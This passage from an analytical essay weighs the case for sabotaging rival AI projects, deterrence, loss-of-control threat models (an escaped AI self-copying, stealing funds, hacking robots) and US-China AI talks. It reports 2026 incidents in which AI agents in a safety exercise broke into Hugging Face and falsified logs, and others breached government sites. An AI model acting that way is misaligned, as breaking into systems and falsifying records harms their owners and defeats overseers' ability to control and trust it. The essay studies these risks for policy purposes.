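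The UAE is considering whether to spread its data-centre campus across the country, put some of it underground and defend it with interceptors. Iraq dispersed its nuclear work after the attack on the Osirak reactor to protect it from further strikes. If other countries do the same with their data centres, the first attacks will make later ones harder.

### Would the victim back down?

Even a fully successful attack could end in disaster if the victim retaliated. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this one of their main objections to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Mazarr later repeated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they warn that each country would watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached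 superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking, which increases the pressure to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war. They argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the world would be calm without MAIM, but it does not show that announcing a policy of sabotage would reduce the danger. A government that expects sabotage may hide its projects, and hidden projects are the most likely to provoke a mistaken attack.

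The United States has also given China reason to fear retaliation. In 2018, the first Trump administration set out a policy that hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as support for vague threats. Wildeford and Delaney argue instead that if the policy keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep China from attacking American data centres, in which case China's threats under MAIM would not be believable.

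Delaney's later review breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader, and gives his own estimate for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both of these hold, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

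Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by just ten percentage points would increase the result to 39 per cent. He also notes that the claims affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

On the last claim, Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. But a president might be afraid to look weak, and might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and then done nothing. Delaney expects a settlement to be easier if China offers to slow its own AI work too, because if it bombed American data centres while expanding its own, it would look as though it was trying to win.

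Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its own and keeps the ability to retaliate. He admits that they don't trust each other enough for promises to solve the problem. His plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces sudden defeat. If he is wrong, a country that kept its promise might find out too late to respond.

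### A small state with somebody else's model

A government that cannot train a leading model might still obtain one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each and would fit on a portable drive. Nvidia showed that the model could run on a single server with eight of its H200 chips. A country could put a few hundred such servers in universities, offices and army bases, and an attacker would have no single site to hit.

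DeepSeek published R1's weights, so nobody needed to steal them. Once a company releases a model's weights, no government can recall the copies. Other companies keep their weights secret, but Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI developers as "remarkably lax". North Korea has skilled hackers, whom the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would pay for 50,000 H100s if North Korea could find a seller.

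A government could also rent chips abroad, perhaps through a company that hid who was paying. An attacker would then have to bomb a third country and destroy machines used by other customers. The data centre's owner could simply close the account, once someone had identified the customer. Rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are would therefore be more useful in this case than a military strike.

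A stolen model would not by itself give a small state a strategic monopoly. The developer would still have the original and far more chips to run it on. If the state had 100 servers and the developer had 100,000 similar ones, the developer could run about a thousand copies for each one the state ran. The state would also fall behind as the developer trained better models, unless it kept stealing them. The state's enemies could still destroy its army or its capital, so its rulers would have as much to fear as before.

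But a small state would not need a monopoly to do great harm with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Other governments would then have to rely on protecting the likely targets and threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI could imitate another country's methods in a cyberattack, making the attacker harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work even if the saboteur is not identified, since a state may fear sabotage whoever is behind it. Retaliation requires identifying the attacker, so a ruler who expects nobody to trace an attack to him has less reason to hold back.

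## Does the risk of losing control of an AI change the case?

The argument about Iraq depended on Saddam Hussein's character, but the risk of losing control of an AI supports a case for acting early even when no leader is mad or reckless. Nobody can deter an escaped AI by threatening its makers' government, so the only time to act is before the system exists, however sensible its builders may be.

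Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI that has escaped human control to a rogue state. North Korea's hackers have stolen billions of dollars, and an escaped AI might do the same, spend the money on computing power and copy itself to data centres in many countries. Unlike North Korea's rulers, who have a capital and an army to lose, the AI would have no single place for an enemy to attack. Threats might work for a while on an AI that still needed people to run power stations, but probably not on a superintelligence that had found ways to do without them.

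### What the argument has to show

An attack on a rival's project would prevent a disaster of this kind only if four things were true:

1. The project is likely to end in a loss of control.
2. The loss of control would be catastrophic.
3. Outsiders can identify the dangerous project in time.
4. Interference would prevent the outcome and not just move it elsewhere.

To argue that losing control is likely, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing excellent research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Today's safeguards are unreliable, and developers could not test the later stages of a recursion without risking the disaster they were testing for. The three conclude that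 in a "full-throttle" recursion, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Barnett and Scher also think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

But nobody has run a full recursion, so these are judgements, not measured frequencies. Hendrycks and colleagues are also describing the fastest kind of recursion. A government might go more slowly and keep people in charge of each step, and its rivals would have to know which kind it was planning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), philosophers who take the danger seriously, write in *Against racing to AGI* that how technically difficult it is to prevent such disasters is an open and hotly disputed question.

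Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate how bad a loss of control could be by describing an AI that hacks into humanoid robots, uses them to make and spread biological weapons, and then runs the world's infrastructure for itself. The main objection is that most losses of control might be far smaller. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, some serious, because he thinks AI will improve gradually and unevenly. Attacking another country's data centres would be a poor remedy for such dangers.

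*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about a loss-of-control crisis called Robot Insurgency. The players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. Such preparations could contain a limited escape but would probably do little against an AI far more capable than everyone trying to stop it. The case for attacking early therefore depends on the worst outcomes, not just accidents, being likely.

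Identifying which project to attack is harder when the worry is loss of control than when it is a strategic monopoly. The attacker needs to know not only how capable a rival's AI will be but also how well its developers can control it, and a careful project may use the same buildings and chips as a careless one. There may not even be a particular project to find. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, until switching the systems off would wreck the economy. A foreign attacker could not prevent this by bombing a data centre.

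Even a well-aimed attack might not remove the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much AI progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on a huge cluster in one place. Sabotage could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but developers could eventually advance without big data centres.

Other developers may carry on after one project is destroyed. Suppose three are racing and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The chance that at least one loses control is about 27 per cent. Destroying one project lowers it to 19 per cent. But if the other two become afraid and hurry, and each now has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, the combined chance goes back up to about 28 per cent.

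The best answer to this objection is that delay gives researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to reach an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence could provide this time, though they worry that rivals would use it to build AI systems designed to work against each other. Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt, rate a world where rivals threaten to sabotage each other as having a medium risk of losing control and a high risk of war.

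### How much risk would a leader accept?

"Better dead than Red" was a Cold War slogan meaning that communist rule would be worse than nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the same attitude could lead officials to accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind. They write that if several countries did this, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

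They contrast this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Some of the project's scientists feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked Compton how large a risk they could accept, Compton said three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

Hendrycks and colleagues place this conversation after Germany's defeat, when the Americans had little to lose by being cautious. In his memoirs, Compton placed it in 1942, when the Americans thought Germany might build a bomb first. He wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. His willingness to lose a race makes him a better example than Hendrycks and colleagues realised. His limit on acceptable risk is less certain. It comes from a 1959 magazine interview, and Hans Bethe,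 who had worked on the physics, later disputed it. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from a superintelligence the way the physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, so a government that applied Compton's limit would not build one.

Leaders might differ both in how likely they think a loss of control is and in how much they mind being defeated. Consider three of them:

- The **worried leader** wants dominance but fears losing control.
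- The **confident leader** thinks the danger is small.
- The **defiant leader** agrees that the danger is large but prefers it to defeat.

None of them has to be irrational. Suppose a leader values winning the race with the AI under control at 1, losing control of it at 0, and defeat at *d*, and estimates the chance of losing control at *p*. If nobody interferes and he is sure to finish first, racing is worth 1 − *p*, which is 1 − *p* − *d* better than defeat. That gain replaces the prize *B* in the earlier MAIM calculation, where a state builds if (1 − *m*) × *B* exceeds the cost *K*, and *m* is the chance of successful sabotage. The table uses invented numbers, with *K* at 0.05.

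| Leader | Chance of losing control (*p*) | Value of defeat (*d*) | Gain from racing | Chance of sabotage needed to stop him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 30% | 0.6 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Confident | 1% | 0.6 | 0.39 | About 87% |
| Defiant | 30% | −0.1 | 0.80 | About 94% |

Threats work best on the worried leader, who has the least to gain. New evidence might stop both him and the confident leader without any threat. If both came to believe that the chance of losing control was 50 per cent, neither would race. The defiant leader still would, because he considers defeat worse than extinction. A reason to think defeat would be tolerable could change his mind. If his rivals somehow persuaded him that *d* was 0.8, he would stop, even if he still put the risk at 30 per cent.

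Real officials may resemble any of these leaders. RAND's *Infinite Potential* also describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players discussed what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. Players who gave more weight to falling behind China than to threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress. They were playing Americans, so the defiant leader would not necessarily be a foreign dictator.

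The loss-of-control argument can therefore apply even to a sensible government, but whether anyone needs to attack that government still depends on its leaders. A leader who worried about losing control of an AI would probably respond to a credible threat or to an agreement that also bound his rivals. An attack is hardest to avoid when a leader dismisses the evidence or would rather die than lose. American officials described Saddam as close to the second type.

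### The same argument against American projects

The argument applies whichever country owns the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival believes the project poses "an unacceptable risk". American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a Chinese official who accepted the argument would have more projects to worry about than an American official would.

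In 2026 he also got some evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI's agents also got into several US government websites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and similar reports about other laboratories followed.

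These incidents make it harder to claim that leading developers have their agents under firm control. They are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since an agent that can break into a website is still far from impossible to switch off. The case for preventive action also requires foreign governments to recognise a dangerous system before it is finished, and they learned of these break-ins only afterwards.

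The Chinese response has been mild. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that China and the United States agree on what counts as a serious loss of control and tell each other quickly when a model escapes. It also called for reporting deadlines and consequences for governments that failed to report. It did not suggest threatening American projects. On 19 November, President Xi Jinping told President Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier that autumn, the newspaper had compared American talk of bombing data centres to terrorism.

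An escaped AI agent could cause a war even if nobody attacked an AI project on purpose. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what would happen if American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or Chinese agents into American infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". China might then retaliate against the United States for an intrusion that no American official had ordered.

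Anyone who would threaten Chinese projects because they might escape control, but exempt American ones, has to show that American developers are much less likely to lose control. The incidents of 2026 put the burden of proof on whoever wants that exemption, but they do not settle which country's developers are more likely to lose control. The world knows about them partly because companies and victims disclosed them, and a Chinese laboratory might have had similar accidents and kept quiet.

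### What critics would do instead

Critics of threatening to attack propose restraint, resilience and inspections, often in combination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game about racing to explain the value of restraint. It starts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one Root used for sabotage. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

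Including the risks of racing lowers two of the payoffs. The payoff when both countries race falls from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 3, because its lead might not last and a country that loses control of its AI does not dominate anybody. A country now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but as with sabotage, each government's best choice now depends on its beliefs about the other.

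Mazarr wants to influence those beliefs. Besides promising not to attack China's AI projects, the United States would use its own new capabilities with restraint, so that China did not expect to be subjugated. The two countries would also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Such a policy might influence the defiant leader, since it makes coming second less frightening.

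A determined racer could accept the promise and use the protection to finish his project. To guard against this, Mazarr proposes that the United States watch China's progress closely and keep investing so that it never falls far behind. That would limit the gains from cheating, but Chinese officials might not be able to tell whether the United States was keeping up or racing.

Resilience does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. In their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller propose making America's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds an economic reason for resilience. He treats AI accidents as a normal part of using the technology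 and argues that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive competitive advantage.

But a racer can protect his data centres too, and protection against sabotage gives him more freedom to take risks. Resilience also does not make a loss of control less likely. It is a sensible strategy if Mazarr is right that the dangers will arrive one at a time, but it would not help if a single escape could kill everyone.

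Inspections could help a worried leader who would stop if he knew that others had. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors. A human inspector might learn commercial or military secrets, but an AI could examine the code at a site and report only whether the developers were building a forbidden kind of model. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states disable AI projects together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cheaters must lose more than they gain. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing this, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. MIRI's draft agreement goes further and allows military force as a last resort.

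A racer could show the inspectors his declared data centres and train the real system somewhere else, as Iraq enriched uranium in secret while inspectors visited its known sites. The hidden site could get smaller as algorithms improved. If he expected a strategic monopoly, he would need to hide the site only until he had it, because sanctions would no longer matter to him after that. Inspectors would therefore have to find the violation, and governments would have to act on it, before he finished.

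### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). (Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence.") The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

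Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first session in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), and the governments scheduled the next one for 27 November. Trump and Xi met in between, on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

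EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

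A warning channel deals with accidents after they happen. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin commentary, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has said he expects to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could give a confident leader evidence from his own laboratories, and he might trust that evidence more than a rival's warnings.

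The talks are unlikely to limit the race soon. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries would allow. But he said talking could still help both governments understand the risks.

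A racer could exploit the dialogue by talking for years while he kept building. He could also attack another country's computers on purpose and falsely report a runaway agent. Even an honest government might delay an alert, because describing what its model had done would reveal to the other side how capable the model was. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two governments protect such information. They could reduce the temptation to lie by agreeing in advance on the evidence a warning should include, such as the agent's logs, but in the Hugging Face case the agents had falsified their logs.
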